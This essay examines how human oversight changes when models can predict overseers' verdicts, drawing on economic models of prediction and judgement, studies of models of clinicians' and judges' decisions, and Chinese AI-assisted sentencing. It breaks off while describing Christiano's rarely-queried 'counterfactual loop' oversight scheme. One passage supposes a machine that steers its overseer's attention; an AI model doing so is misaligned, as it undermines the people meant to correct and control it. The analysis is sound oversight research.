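# What happens to human oversight when models learn to predict human judgement

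## The division of labour between prediction and judgement

Human oversight of a machine means that a person or group has the authority to approve, reject or correct what the machine does. It usually rests on a division of labour in which the machine estimates what is true or what will happen, and the person decides what to do about it. For example, a bank's software can estimate the chance that a card payment is fraudulent. When the estimate is neither very high nor very low, a person has to weigh the harm of turning away an honest customer against the harm of paying a thief.

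Suppose one reviewer at a bank has made that choice for several years, and the bank has recorded every case. The bank can use these records to train a second program to predict her answers. If the program matches her nineteen times out of twenty, the bank has to decide whether to keep asking her and, if so, what purpose her answers serve. Developers of language models face a version of this decision with the people who rate their models' answers, and hospitals may eventually face it with patients who can no longer speak for themselves.

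### The terms

University of Toronto economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) formally model this division in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. They define *prediction* as using available information to estimate missing information, such as tomorrow's weather or the right label for an unlabelled photograph. *Judgement* is working out how good or bad an outcome would be when nobody has been able to write down the standard in advance.

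The card payment example comes from *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019). A bank that knew for certain which payments were fraudulent would need almost no judgement, because it should obviously accept the honest payments and refuse the fraudulent ones. If the bank is unsure, it has to work out how bad each mistake would be, which takes time and effort.

The *overseer* is the person or group with formal authority to approve, reject or correct what a machine does. A *verdict* is one decision by an overseer on one case, such as a rating, an approval or a prison sentence. A *verdict predictor* is any model that estimates the verdict a person would give, like the bank's second program.

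A person's verdict can depend on how much time she has. A reviewer rushing through forty cases may refuse a payment that she would have approved after phoning the customer. Her *considered verdict* is the one she would reach with enough time and information. A program trained on her hurried verdicts estimates those instead. A *blind verdict* is one she gives before seeing the machine's prediction of it. If her screen already shows "refuse", her agreement is weak evidence that the prediction was right, because seeing it may have led her to agree.

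A verdict is *decisive* if a different verdict would have led to a different outcome. If a bank logs its reviewer's opinion but acts on the software's estimate regardless, the reviewer's verdicts are not decisive. *Rubber-stamping* is approving without examining, so that the approval carries no information about the case. A rubber-stamped approval can still be decisive if, for example, a refusal would have stopped a payment. Assessing oversight in a given system therefore requires finding out exactly what the machine predicts, whether anyone still collects a real verdict, whether the prediction influenced that verdict, and whether the verdict can still change the outcome.

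### A safe action and a risky one

The 2018 model has one decision-maker and two actions. The safe action yields S whatever happens. The risky action yields R if the state of the world is good and r if it is bad, with R > S > r. Good and bad are equally likely, and the average of R and r is below S, so a decision-maker who knows nothing more chooses the safe action.

Prediction is represented by a single number, e, the probability that the machine reveals the true state. When the revealed state is good, which happens half of the time, the person switches to the risky action. The expected payoff is therefore S + e(R − S)/2. All of the gain comes from taking the risky action when the person knows it is the right one.

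Judgement matters because R is only a first estimate. With total probability ρ, the risky action has a hidden attribute that nobody could have described beforehand. Half of these attributes are opportunities, which raise the good-state payoff to R + Δ, and half are costs, which lower it to R − Δ. For the bank, the risky action is to approve the payment. An opportunity might be a customer stranded abroad who will remember the favour for years. A cost might be a genuine cardholder whom a swindler has talked into making the payment.

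Agrawal and colleagues treat noticing an opportunity and noticing a cost as separate skills, so a person who thinks about the case notices each, if it is there, with its own probability. They also assume Δ is large enough that someone who has spotted an opportunity will take the risk even without knowing the state, and someone who has spotted a cost will play safe even when the state is certainly good.

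Judgement is valuable only when it changes the decision. Without prediction, the person would have played safe anyway, so judgement changes the decision only if it reveals an opportunity in the risky action. With good prediction, the person is often about to take the risky action because the machine predicts that conditions are good, so judgement changes the decision only if it reveals a hidden drawback. Better prediction therefore makes spotting opportunities less valuable and spotting drawbacks more valuable.

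The paper uses only symbols, but a numerical example makes the effect easier to see. In this example, R = 8, S = 5, r = 0, Δ = 4 and ρ = 0.4, and the person notices every hidden attribute. Opportunities and costs then each arise in a fifth of cases.

| Chance that the machine reveals the state (e) | Payoff without judgement | Added by spotting opportunities | Added by spotting costs | Payoff with judgement |
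|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0.20 | 0 | 5.20 |
| 0.5 | 5.75 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 5.90 |
| 1 | 6.50 | 0 | 0.10 | 6.60 |

With no prediction, a person who notices a hidden opportunity can swap a safe payoff of 5 for a gamble between 12 and 0, which is worth 6 on average. This gains 1 in a fifth of cases, or 0.2 on average. With perfect prediction, a person who notices a hidden cost can swap a risky action that would pay 4 for a safe one that pays 5. Hidden costs also arise in a fifth of cases, but noticing one changes the person's choice only when the state is good, which is half the time, so the average gain is 0.1. When the state is bad, the person was already playing safe.

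The slogan that cheap prediction makes human judgement more valuable is true only for some payoffs. In this example, better prediction halves the total value of judgement. For a person equally good at noticing both kinds of attribute, the paper's condition for prediction to raise the value of judgement is that S − r exceeds 2(R − S), meaning that the downside of the risk is more than twice the upside. Here S − r is 5 and 2(R − S) is 6, so the condition narrowly fails. If the safe payoff rises to 5.5, the condition holds, and judgement adds 0.1 without prediction and 0.15 with perfect prediction.

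Regardless of such details, the most important result for oversight is that when a person works with a good predictor, the person's contribution is the power to veto.

In an extension of the model, the machine can be wrong when it reports a good state, and its designers must trade off how often it makes predictions against how reliable they are. If R and r are no further apart than Δ, a person who is better at spotting hidden costs should prefer more frequent but less reliable predictions, because they can limit the damage from errors by switching to the safe action. This holds only as long as the person keeps checking for hidden costs.

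### Formal and real authority

In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, the actual power over what happens. In their setting, a superior has the right to decide but cannot attend to every matter, so a subordinate who has gathered the information ends up settling some of them. Agrawal and colleagues apply this distinction in their 2018 paper, with a machine as the subordinate.

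The person now faces many kinds of case, which differ in Δ, the size of what might be hidden in them. She can exercise judgement in the kinds she monitors, but the machine's prediction determines the action in the rest, so the machine has real authority there even though she keeps her formal authority. The more kinds of case she monitors, the less likely she is to notice a hidden cost in any one of them.

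Suppose the earlier example, still with perfect prediction, also includes a second, equally common kind of case in which Δ is 7. Spotting every hidden cost is worth 0.1 per case where Δ is 4 and 0.4 per case where Δ is 7. If the overseer watches only the high-stakes cases and misses nothing, she gains 0.4 for each pair of cases, one of each kind. If watching both kinds tires her so that she catches only 70 per cent of hidden costs, she gains 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 per pair. She therefore does better to ignore the low-stakes cases, even though checking any single one of them while she still catches every hidden cost would improve the expected result. The paper's general finding is that, below a cut-off value of Δ, the person leaves cases to the machine, including cases she would have decided better herself.

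Better prediction can raise the cut-off, and so widen the machine's real authority, but only when, roughly, the overseer gains more by judging her existing cases better than by adding new ones. Greater complexity, meaning that high-Δ cases become more frequent, always raises the cut-off in the model. As the work gets harder, the overseer therefore concentrates on fewer kinds of case and examines those more closely, though one might have expected her to take over more of the work.

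If a company requires her signature on the unwatched cases too, she will approve them without checking, as reviewers of coding agents often seem to do by habit, and in the model she is right to do so. But the argument assumes that she knows before looking which kinds of case could hide something large, and that the machine has no interests that conflict with hers. A real reviewer often doesn't know which cases to check, because a dangerous request may look exactly like the forty harmless ones before it. Aghion and Tirole allowed for a subordinate who gains privately from having authority, but Agrawal and colleagues set that possibility aside. The case for leaving small matters unwatched would be weaker if the machine might steer its overseer's attention.

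### When interventions become training data

Up to this point, judgement stays with the person by definition, since it consists of whatever nobody can describe well enough to program. According to the conclusion of the 2018 paper, however, this works only in a static setting. When a person overrules the machine because of a hidden cost, the intervention is data. After enough interventions, the machine may be able to infer when such costs arise and stop recommending the risky action in similar circumstances, in which case prediction replaces judgement at the margin.

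Predicting a decision-maker has precedents. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, recall that in 1987 the economist John Rust fitted a statistical model to the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. The model could stand in for Zurcher's sense of when a bus would break down. They also describe how developers of self-driving vehicles recorded what human drivers saw and did over millions of kilometres so that a machine could predict what a driver would do next.

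This is compatible with the companion chapter, in which Agrawal and colleagues assume that finding out the payoffs "is not a prediction problem", because predicting a verdict is different from doing the work that produced it. In earlier cases, the reviewer worked out what an insulted customer costs. The bank's second program only estimates what she would say about a new case. The estimate is good for as long as new cases resemble the old ones and the reviewer would still weigh them as she used to.

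The 2018 paper sketches how a company could deliberately bring the replacement about. The machine might return predictions more often, to prompt people to consider the alternatives. At other times the company might withhold the prediction and watch what people do without it. In the paper's model, a person who already has a favourable prediction takes the risky action whether or not she notices an opportunity, so the record doesn't show whether she noticed one. A machine that learns only from people who have seen its predictions therefore learns mostly from their vetoes. Decisions made without a prediction also show when people notice opportunities.

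The attention model implies a further difficulty, which the paper does not discuss. The overseer never intervenes in the cases she has rationally stopped watching. A program that counts a lack of intervention as approval will learn that nothing in those cases is ever wrong, and its growing confidence gives her another reason not to check them. This is a *feedback loop*, in which predictions influence the verdicts that then train or test the predictor.

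Agrawal and colleagues name several limits on how far judgement can turn into prediction:

- Some events are too rare. American presidential elections come once every four years, and a machine may never see enough of them even if it observes every human judgement along the way.
- Privacy restricts the data. Where people refuse to give a machine certain information, judgement has to fill the gap.
- The machine needs a willing trainer, and employees who expect it to replace them have a reason to sabotage the training.

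All of these are shortages of data, and none shows that judgement is unpredictable in principle. Unwilling trainers are a serious obstacle where someone must teach the model, but much less of one at a bank that already records every decision in its ordinary work. Rare events look like the hardest limit to overcome, because a hidden drawback that occurs often enough to fill a training set has probably been noticed already.

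The paper closes, however, by acknowledging that less human judgement might improve many decisions. In its model, human judgement is accurate whenever a person exercises it, but psychologists and behavioural economists have documented the biases of real judgement at length. A predictor could also make those biases worse, and the paper leaves open which would happen. Psychologists had reason to think that less human judgement could help decades earlier, when equations fitted to clinicians' diagnoses turned out to be more accurate than the clinicians.

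### What the authors have said since 2024

In public the three have mostly kept to the simple version. Agrawal, in an interview for the Technology Policy Institute's *The Economics of AI* (2024), compared prediction and judgement to golf clubs and golf balls, because when one gets cheaper, the other becomes more valuable. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2024), in *Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine*, applied the same view to systems that write and draw, and argued that using them well still requires human judgement. Neither statement includes the 2018 qualification that some judgement loses value.

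*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) redefines the categories of judgement. It models a worker who improves a piece of work step by step until no further improvement comes to mind. *Opportunity judgement* is the chance, γ, of seeing the next improvement. *Payoff judgement* is the ability to tell what to do with a result, as when a doctor uses a diagnosis to choose a treatment. In the simplest version, if each improvement is worth M, the whole process is worth γM/(1 − γ). That is M for a worker with γ = 0.5 and 4M for one with γ = 0.8, so a tool that raises M helps the second worker four times as much. Better tools therefore always make opportunity judgement more valuable. In the 2018 model, better prediction made spotting opportunities less valuable. The two results are compatible because "opportunity" meant a hidden bonus in a single gamble in 2018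 and means the next idea in a long piece of work in the newer model. The 2018 model is the closer fit for an overseer who approves or rejects single actions.

The 2025 paper also argues that better tools may make full automation less attractive. An automated system has to use judgement that somebody fixed in advance, and small losses compound. If a system sees only nine-tenths as many opportunities as the worker with γ = 0.8, its γ is 0.72, and the process is worth about 2.6M, a loss of more than a third. Meanwhile, better tools keep increasing what a person can achieve with them. But this argument depends on the automated system's judgement staying constant while the tools improve. If every human correction goes back into training, as the same researchers conjectured in 2018, the system's judgement gets closer to human judgement with each round, and the worker's advantage can disappear.

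Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb write in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (2025) that more sophisticated AI may change which forms of judgement remain scarce. In *Genius on Demand* (2025), they find that AI could completely displace routine knowledge workers in the long run if its efficiency comes close to that of human geniuses.

In *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, an interview on the podcast Justified Posteriors, Goldfarb was asked whether prediction will replace judgement. He said that with enough data one can in principle learn to predict judgement, and that people then "move up the stack" to higher-order decisions. He credited the idea to the economist Andrea Prat, who had commented on the three authors' early work. The limits he listed differ from those given in 2018. There may never be enough data. Tastes also change, so a predictor trained on last year's verdicts can be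 wrong about this year's. People never state much of what they want from a task. And nobody observes what would have happened under the decision not taken. One of the hosts objected that this is also true when people make the decision, and Goldfarb agreed.

For Goldfarb, judgement also includes deciding how much effort to spend on getting a prediction right. The same host suggested that the model may already have that judgement too. Goldfarb answered that the model will still be imperfect in some places, and that people then have to decide how to act on a prediction that might be wrong. They might have to decide, for instance, whether to treat a system that is right 99.99 per cent of the time differently from one that is right 99.9999 per cent of the time. Goldfarb's final argument is that machines built to serve people need people to tell them what they want. That seems right as a matter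 of authority, but it doesn't settle how often anyone has to ask them.

Gans still describes the weighing of costs as "uniquely human" in UX Magazine's *What AI as Cheap Prediction Means for Enterprise*. In the same conversation he says that a program from a company he co-founded answers students' questions in a professor's place, and that 99 per cent of its answers are the sort he would give. This is an offhand estimate. Testing it would require *spot checks* (real human verdicts on randomly chosen cases), with Gans answering each question before seeing the program's reply.

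Even a well-measured 99 per cent agreement rate would be hard to interpret. In the worked example with perfect prediction, a machine with no judgement takes the same action as the perfect overseer in 90 per cent of cases, because her judgement changes the action only when the state is good and a hidden cost is present. If hidden attributes were ten times rarer, agreement would rise to 99 per cent, although the machine would still have no judgement. Whether the remaining 1 per cent matters depends on Δ, the size of what the machine missed, which the agreement rate does not measure.

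## Clinicians and judges compared with models of their own decisions

When a program trained on a person's decisions disagrees with that person, sometimes the person is wrong. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg (1970) found that simple equations fitted to clinicians' diagnoses were usually more accurate than the clinicians. This finding is probably the best argument for letting a verdict predictor replace the person it imitates.

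### Equations fitted to clinicians

Goldberg had in mind decisions where people rarely learn whether they were right. For example, a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre estimates how likely each caller is to attempt suicide, but only occasionally hears what happened afterwards. If the centre had good records of outcomes, it could fit a formula to them, and Goldberg considered it settled that such formulas do better than clinicians. Without those records, the centre can only fit a formula to the psychologist's estimates. Goldberg wanted to know whether that formula could be more accurate than the estimates themselves.

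To find out, he needed a task where he knew the right answers but could keep them out of the equations. The psychologist Paul Meehl had collected test results from 861 psychiatric patients at seven American hospitals and clinics. Each patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis, which involves a loss of contact with reality, or neurosis, which does not. Each had also taken the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that produces 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated every patient from these scores alone, on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

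For each psychologist, Goldberg used linear regression to find 11 weights, one per score, that made the weighted sum of the scores match that psychologist's ratings as closely as possible. He did not use the diagnoses to fit these equations. He then measured how well the ratings and the weighted sums each correlated with the diagnoses, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. The correlation averaged 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the equations. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 equations were more accurate than the psychologists they modelled. When Goldberg fitted the equations to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

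### Why a copy can be better than the original

Goldberg explained the result with the *lens model equation*, which splits a person's accuracy into parts:

accuracy = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

Every term is a correlation across a set of cases that all come with the same kinds of information (in Goldberg's study, the 11 scores).

- **Re** measures how closely the best possible weighted sum of the information matches the truth.
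- **Rs** measures how closely a weighted sum can match the person's verdicts. It is low if she treats similar cases differently from one day to the next.
- **G** is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is high if she weighs the information in roughly the right way.
- **C** is the correlation between what the two sums leave over, meaning the part of the truth that the best sum misses and the part of her verdicts that her own sum misses. It is positive if she notices something real that a weighted sum leaves out.

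The model of the judge is her own weighted sum, applied the same way every time, so its accuracy is G·Re. Suppose G = 0.7, Re = 0.5, Rs = 0.8 and C = 0. The judge's accuracy is then 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.28, while her model's is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. She is a fifth less accurate than her model because of tiredness, distraction and changes of mood. These values are close to those of Goldberg's typical psychologist, who had a G of 0.68, an Re of 0.46 and an Rs of 0.77.

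The judge does better than her model when C is large enough. In the example, the second half of the equation comes to about 0.52 × C, so this happens once C exceeds about 0.13. With C = 0.3, she would score 0.44 and the model would still score 0.35. C can be large if the judge knows something that the model leaves out. For example, a doctor who has talked to a patient may know things that do not appear in the test results. C can also be positive if the judge combines the same information in a way that no weighted sum can reproduce.

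Goldberg's psychologists saw only the scores, and their average C was 0.08. They picked up something that the weighted sums missed, but not enough to make up for their inconsistency. In one of the seven groups of patients, C reached 0.19 and the psychologists were more accurate than their models (0.20 against 0.13).

Averaging is another way to remove inconsistency. When Goldberg averaged all 29 ratings of each patient, accuracy rose to 0.35, and a model fitted to the averages did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already raised Rs from 0.77 to 0.89, which left little inconsistency for a model to remove. The average also kept whatever the psychologists had noticed beyond the weighted sum. But averaging requires every psychologist to rate every patient. Goldberg concluded that, if his findings held for other kinds of decision, it would rarely, if ever, be worth continuing to employ a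 person instead of a model of that person.

Neither method corrects a mistake that everyone makes. Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser warned in 1965, in a passage that Goldberg quotes, that if judges share a misconception about the value of some information, a simulation of them will reproduce it. In the equation, a shared misconception appears as a low G, which limits the person and the model equally. A statistical formula that added three of the MMPI scores and subtracted two others reached 0.44, well above the average of the 29 psychologists. Where someone can observe outcomes, training a model on those outcomes is better than training it to copy people's judgements.

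### What the models had captured

In 1971, Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, found the same effect in his own department's graduate admissions. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) describes how, in 1969, the faculty rated 111 students admitted between 1964 and 1967 on a scale from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). The admissions committee's original ratings correlated 0.19 with these later ones. A model of the committee that used only an applicant's test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their college correlated 0.25 with them.

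The committee's figure comes from only 23 of the students, because the committee changed its rating scale slightly from year to year. The study also leaves out the applicants the committee rejected, so it can't show how well the committee chose whom to admit, which was its main job.

Dawes at first gave much the same explanation as Goldberg, that experts follow valid principles poorly and a model extracts those principles. A year later, in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), he wrote "I was wrong." At his request, a research assistant had built 10,000 models for each of several tasks. Their weights were random except for direction, so that higher test scores always counted in an applicant's favour. On average these models did about as well as the models of the experts, and sometimes much better. Putting all the factors on a common scale and weighting them equally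 did better still.

| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
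| Oregon faculty's ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The exact weights matter little because quite different weights produce similar rankings. Suppose one person counts grades twice as much as test scores and another does the opposite. If grades and test scores are unrelated and on the same scale, the two people's totals still have a correlation of 0.8. When grades and test scores are positively related, as they usually are, the totals agree even more closely.

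This weakens the claim that a verdict predictor preserves the overseer's judgement in a purer form. A model can outperform an expert after learning little more from her than whether each factor counts for or against. The models of the judges clearly beat the random models only in the ellipse task, where the experimenters had set the values with a formula.

Dawes still saw an essential role for people in deciding what to look at. He cites a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. The doctors' overall ratings of severity had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived. The doctors had also recorded individual features of each biopsy, and a regression on those features did predict survival, which showed that they could identify the relevant information but combined it poorly.

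One objection to all of these comparisons is that a correlation doesn't measure how serious each mistake is. Dawes replied that most such decisions involve picking the best few candidates from a list, so what matters is a good ranking. That reply is reasonable for graduate admissions but less convincing for an overseer who approves or rejects one action at a time, like the bank reviewer in the previous section, because a single hidden harm can outweigh the benefit of ranking a thousand ordinary cases slightly better.

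### What later reviews found

The effect has held up, though it looks modest for experts. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks and 1,110 models of individual people or groups. "Bootstrapping" is the field's name for replacing a person with a model of that person. On average, the models' correlation with the truth was 0.07 higher than the people's, and it was higher in 42 of the 52 tasks. The gain was 0.12 over novices, who were mostly students, and 0.03 over experts.

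The 95 per cent confidence interval for experts runs from −0.07 to 0.10, so replacing a typical expert with a model might bring no gain. Kaufmann and Wittmann found no clear evidence that expertise made a difference. When they corrected for measurement error in a subset of the studies, the estimated overall gain rose to 0.23. They excluded studies in which people received feedback on their accuracy, reasoning that people in real jobs rarely get any. The models were therefore compared only with people who had no such chance to learn from their mistakes.

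In a few tasks, people clearly outperformed the models of their own judgments. Ten clinicians who estimated patients' IQs from inkblot tests beat their models by about 0.15. Insurance managers predicting which salesmen would succeed beat theirs by 0.08, and polygraph interpreters by 0.06. More generally, Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed 259 task environments from 78 papers in *Determinants of linear judgment* and found that people were fairly accurate on average.

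Sometimes a person outperforms a model only because the model is badly built. In a 1976 study by Robert Libby, 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 companies would go bankrupt. They were right 74 per cent of the time, and the models of their judgements were right 72 per cent of the time. Goldberg rescaled some financial ratios that had very lopsided distributions and fitted the models again, after which 72 per cent of the models beat their loan officers. Dawes added that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80 per cent of the companies correctly.

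### Bail judges

In most of these studies, the person and the model were given the same written information. As Dawes acknowledged in 1972, this excludes anything a clinician can learn only in person, such as whether she likes the patient. Bail hearings are a harder test for a model because it has only the records, while the judge also sees the defendant.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied New York City judges who decided whether defendants should wait for trial in jail or at home. The decision depends on what the defendant would do if released. Researchers can observe this only for defendants who were released, the same gap as in Dawes's admissions data. To address this gap, Kleinberg and colleagues used differences in leniency among judges who handle similar cases. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released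 and had a model choose which of them to jail as well, until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge. This let them compare the behaviour of the remaining defendants with that of the defendants the stricter judge had released.

In one simulation, a model trained on outcomes reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent compared with the judges' decisions, without jailing more people. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model on the judges' own decisions, as Goldberg had done with clinicians. Releasing the defendants this second model predicted the judges would release also led to less crime than the judges' actual decisions, though the reduction was smaller.

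This is stronger evidence than Goldberg's that a model of someone's decisions can outperform that person, because the judges had information the model lacked and still did worse. Whatever they responded to in the courtroom seems to have added more error than useful information. But the test measures only what defendants did after release. A judge may also care that a defendant in jail would lose a job or leave children without a parent, so a decision that looks like a mistake on this measure may be a deliberate trade-off.

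A judge can be very predictable without being good. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law*, which draws on half a million American asylum decisions by 441 judges, proposes treating early predictability as a sign of indifference. If a program can forecast a ruling before the hearing, what was said there may have made little difference. The program could match a judge almost perfectly because she had stopped examining her cases. Replacing her with it might not change many rulings, but it would not consider what the applicant said either.

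### Predicted sentences on the judge's desk

Goldberg's study could compare clinicians with models only because the clinicians all made their judgments without seeing the models' predictions. In Chinese criminal courts, judges often receive the prediction before they decide.

The best-known example is Shanghai's "206" system, which the Shanghai High People's Court developed with iFlyTek. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *China* (2025), a survey of AI in the country's criminal justice system, more than 400 officials from the courts, the prosecution service and the police advised about 300 iFlyTek employees on the legal standards that the software should apply. The software's first task was to check that case files contained all the required evidence. It also extracts the circumstances of the offence and the sentence from each past case, and uses them to predict and recommend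 sentences in new cases. The system is now in its fourth version.

*When Algorithms Meet Justice*, by Wu and Lin, summarises the research behind their longer article *Access to technology, access to justice* (2025), on how prosecutors and courts use the system. A prosecutor enters the details of a case, and the software finds similar past cases and recommends an outcome. It uses more than 50 variables, from the suspect's employment history to whether the victim has forgiven the accused. Prosecutors also use the predictions in plea negotiations, where they may show a defendant the predicted range, perhaps three to five years, and offer to recommend the lower end in return for a guilty plea. Such cases now make up 87 per cent of criminal cases in China.

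The software estimates what courts have usually done in cases like this one, so it is closer to Goldberg's model of the averaged judgements of 29 psychologists than to a model of one particular judge. Goldberg's figures offer some reason to expect such a model to do better than a typical individual. However, he could check his model against actual diagnoses, whereas there is no independent record of the correct sentence for a theft.

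It is hard to establish how widely Chinese courts rely on such tools. In *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, Chen cites a statement by the Supreme People's Court that AI has a role in every verdict, and a court report that it has cut judges' workload by more than a third. According to the Blavatnik School's survey, some courts are better equipped than others.

### Alerts when a judge departs from the prediction

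A judge who can freely ignore a recommendation still largely makes her own decision, but some Chinese courts make recommendations harder to ignore. Luo's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, based on fieldwork and an analysis of official documents, describes rules that require judges to search for similar cases before they rule. An algorithm selects the cases, and court authorities often define what counts as similar. If a draft judgment differs from past rulings or administrative guidelines, the software raises an alert, and some platforms propose a correction. The judge must then justify the difference to the court's leadership before going ahead. One provincial High Court described the change as a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person."

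The High People's Court platform in Jiangsu province compares the predicted sentence with the actual one and issues a warning when the difference exceeds a fixed threshold. The Blavatnik School's survey does not give the threshold, but suppose it is a quarter of the predicted sentence. If the prediction is 36 months, the judge can choose anything from 27 to 45 months without a warning. A judge who thinks 24 months is right can either write a justification for her superiors or give 27 months instead. If many judges adjusted their sentences to avoid warnings, sentences would cluster just inside the threshold, and a court could check its own records for that pattern.

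Guidance from the Supreme People's Court in 2022 treats AI as an aid to judicial discretion, and the decision officially remains with the judge. But she has to explain herself to the people who manage her only when she disagrees with the prediction. Some of the real authority therefore passes to the software and to whoever decides which cases are similar.

An alert appears whenever a judge departs from the usual pattern, whether the sentence is careless, which lowers Rs in the lens model, or reflects something the software missed, which raises C. A written justification could separate the two cases, since a judge with a good reason can state it and a careless one will struggle to. Asking for reasons is therefore sensible, but the problem is that only judges who disagree are asked, and their answers go to managers who want uniform results. Luo argues that this practice creates a presumption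 against independent reasoning.

The defendant and the defendant's lawyer are often the people most likely to know what the software has left out. Wu and Lin report that defence lawyers have no access to the 206 system and often do not know that anyone is using it. They can't argue that the supposedly similar cases are different, or point out that the 50 variables omit a relevant fact.

### What a higher acceptance rate shows

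The best available numbers on the 206 system concern sentencing recommendations that prosecutors make to judges. Using data from the Shanghai prosecution service, Wu and Lin found that judges accepted 75.8 per cent of recommendations made with AI support and 65.6 per cent of those made without it. Cases with AI support also took 23 per cent less time.

Higher acceptance could mean that the software forecasts judges well or that judges have become more deferential. A prosecutor who knows what sentence a court would normally give can recommend it, and the judge will accept it because she would have chosen something similar anyway. But suppose the software did not improve the recommendations, and judges left to themselves would still have accepted 65.6 per cent. If they deferred on three in ten of the recommendations they would otherwise have refused, acceptance would reach about 76 per cent.

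In Wu and Lin's fieldwork, prosecutors who saw the system's recommendation first found it very hard to depart from it, even when the details of the case might have justified a different sentence. This effect, called anchoring, can also affect a judge who sees the same number or a recommendation derived from it. According to Wu and Lin, prosecutors and judges also have a motive to defer to the software, because they can then blame the algorithm or its developer if the sentence turns out to be wrong.

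The mix of cases could also matter. If prosecutors used the software more often for routine thefts than for complicated frauds, the cases handled with it would have gone faster and met with less resistance even without it. The time saved could come from finding precedents faster or from thinking less about the sentence.

A court could separate these explanations, which could easily both be true, with a fairly simple experiment. In a random sample of cases, some with AI support and some without, the judge would write down a sentence before seeing either the prosecutor's recommendation or the software's prediction. If the AI-supported recommendations were closer to these blind sentences, the software would be forecasting judges better. If judges accepted recommendations far from their blind sentences more often when AI was involved, they would be deferring to it.

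### Consistency and first opinions

The system can be useful even if its forecasts are imperfect. If two people commit the same offence in the same circumstances and one gets twice the sentence because a different judge was on duty, at least one of them has been treated unfairly. Judges in different courtrooms can't see each other's cases, so a tool that shows them what other judges have decided addresses a weakness of individual judgement. Wu and Lin's data suggest that the 206 system has made sentencing more consistent and reduced arbitrary detention. Goldberg's result also supports the case for consistency, since the models outperformed most of the clinicians just by removing inconsistency.

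But consistency improves accuracy only if the usual pattern is roughly right. If courts have habitually been too harsh on defendants without steady jobs, a system trained on their sentences will recommend the same harshness to every judge. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, studied a related problem in screening job applicants. In his model, an algorithm can remove the biases in past human decisions only if those decisions were noisy enough, and otherwise it preserves or worsens them. Noise helps because inconsistent recruiters sometimes hire people they would normally reject, and the employer then finds out how those people perform.

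Kleinberg and colleagues likewise depended on differences between lenient and strict judges to learn which defendants could safely be released. A court that removed all such variation would treat similar defendants alike, but would find it much harder to learn whether a different sentence would have been better. The next system would also be trained on those uniform sentences.

Wu and Lin propose requiring judges to form an initial opinion before they consult the AI. This would keep most of the software's benefit, because a judge whose initial opinion was far from the usual sentence could still look at similar cases and reconsider. If she also wrote her opinion down, the court would have a record of how often the prediction changed her mind, and in which direction.

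The order of events would matter because, in a plea case, the prosecutor's recommendation may already contain the software's prediction, and a judge who read it before forming her opinion would have seen the prediction indirectly. The judge's superiors should probably not see her first opinion, because she could avoid trouble by writing down what she expected the software to predict, which an experienced judge could guess fairly well. Writing an opinion in every case would also use up some of the 23 per cent of time saved, although a random sample might be enough for measurement.

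The European Union's AI Act requires institutions that use high-risk AI systems to have competent people oversee them, and a court might assign this to the judges who use the software. Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, concludes that the task is too big for those judges alone and proposes a different way of involving judges in oversight. One difficulty is that a judge sees only her own cases. She may notice that a prediction looks too harsh for the person in front of her, but she can't tell whether the software is too harsh on similar people in other courtrooms. To find out, someone would have to compare its predictions with blind opinions from many judges.

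## Machines that act on what an overseer would say

Wu and Lin want judges to form an opinion in every case before they see a prediction. In the 2010s Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), proposed nearly the reverse. His machine acts on its prediction of what the overseer would say and almost never asks her. This was a thought experiment about how much oversight would lose if such predictions were very good. In 2021 Christiano and two colleagues published another thought experiment, in which a diamond disappears even though the machine predicts the overseer's verdict perfectly.

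### The human in the counterfactual loop

Christiano sets out the scheme in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, a wiki page that begins with three familiar kinds of supervision. A fully autonomous system runs without any. With a human in the loop, the system does what a person tells it to do. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. Christiano's alternative works as follows:

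1. When the system reaches a decision that calls for human feedback, it flips a biased coin, which comes up heads perhaps 0.001 per cent of the time.
2. If the coin comes up heads, a person receives the relevant background and gives her feedback. She can take hours over it, and her answer may arrive long after the system has acted.
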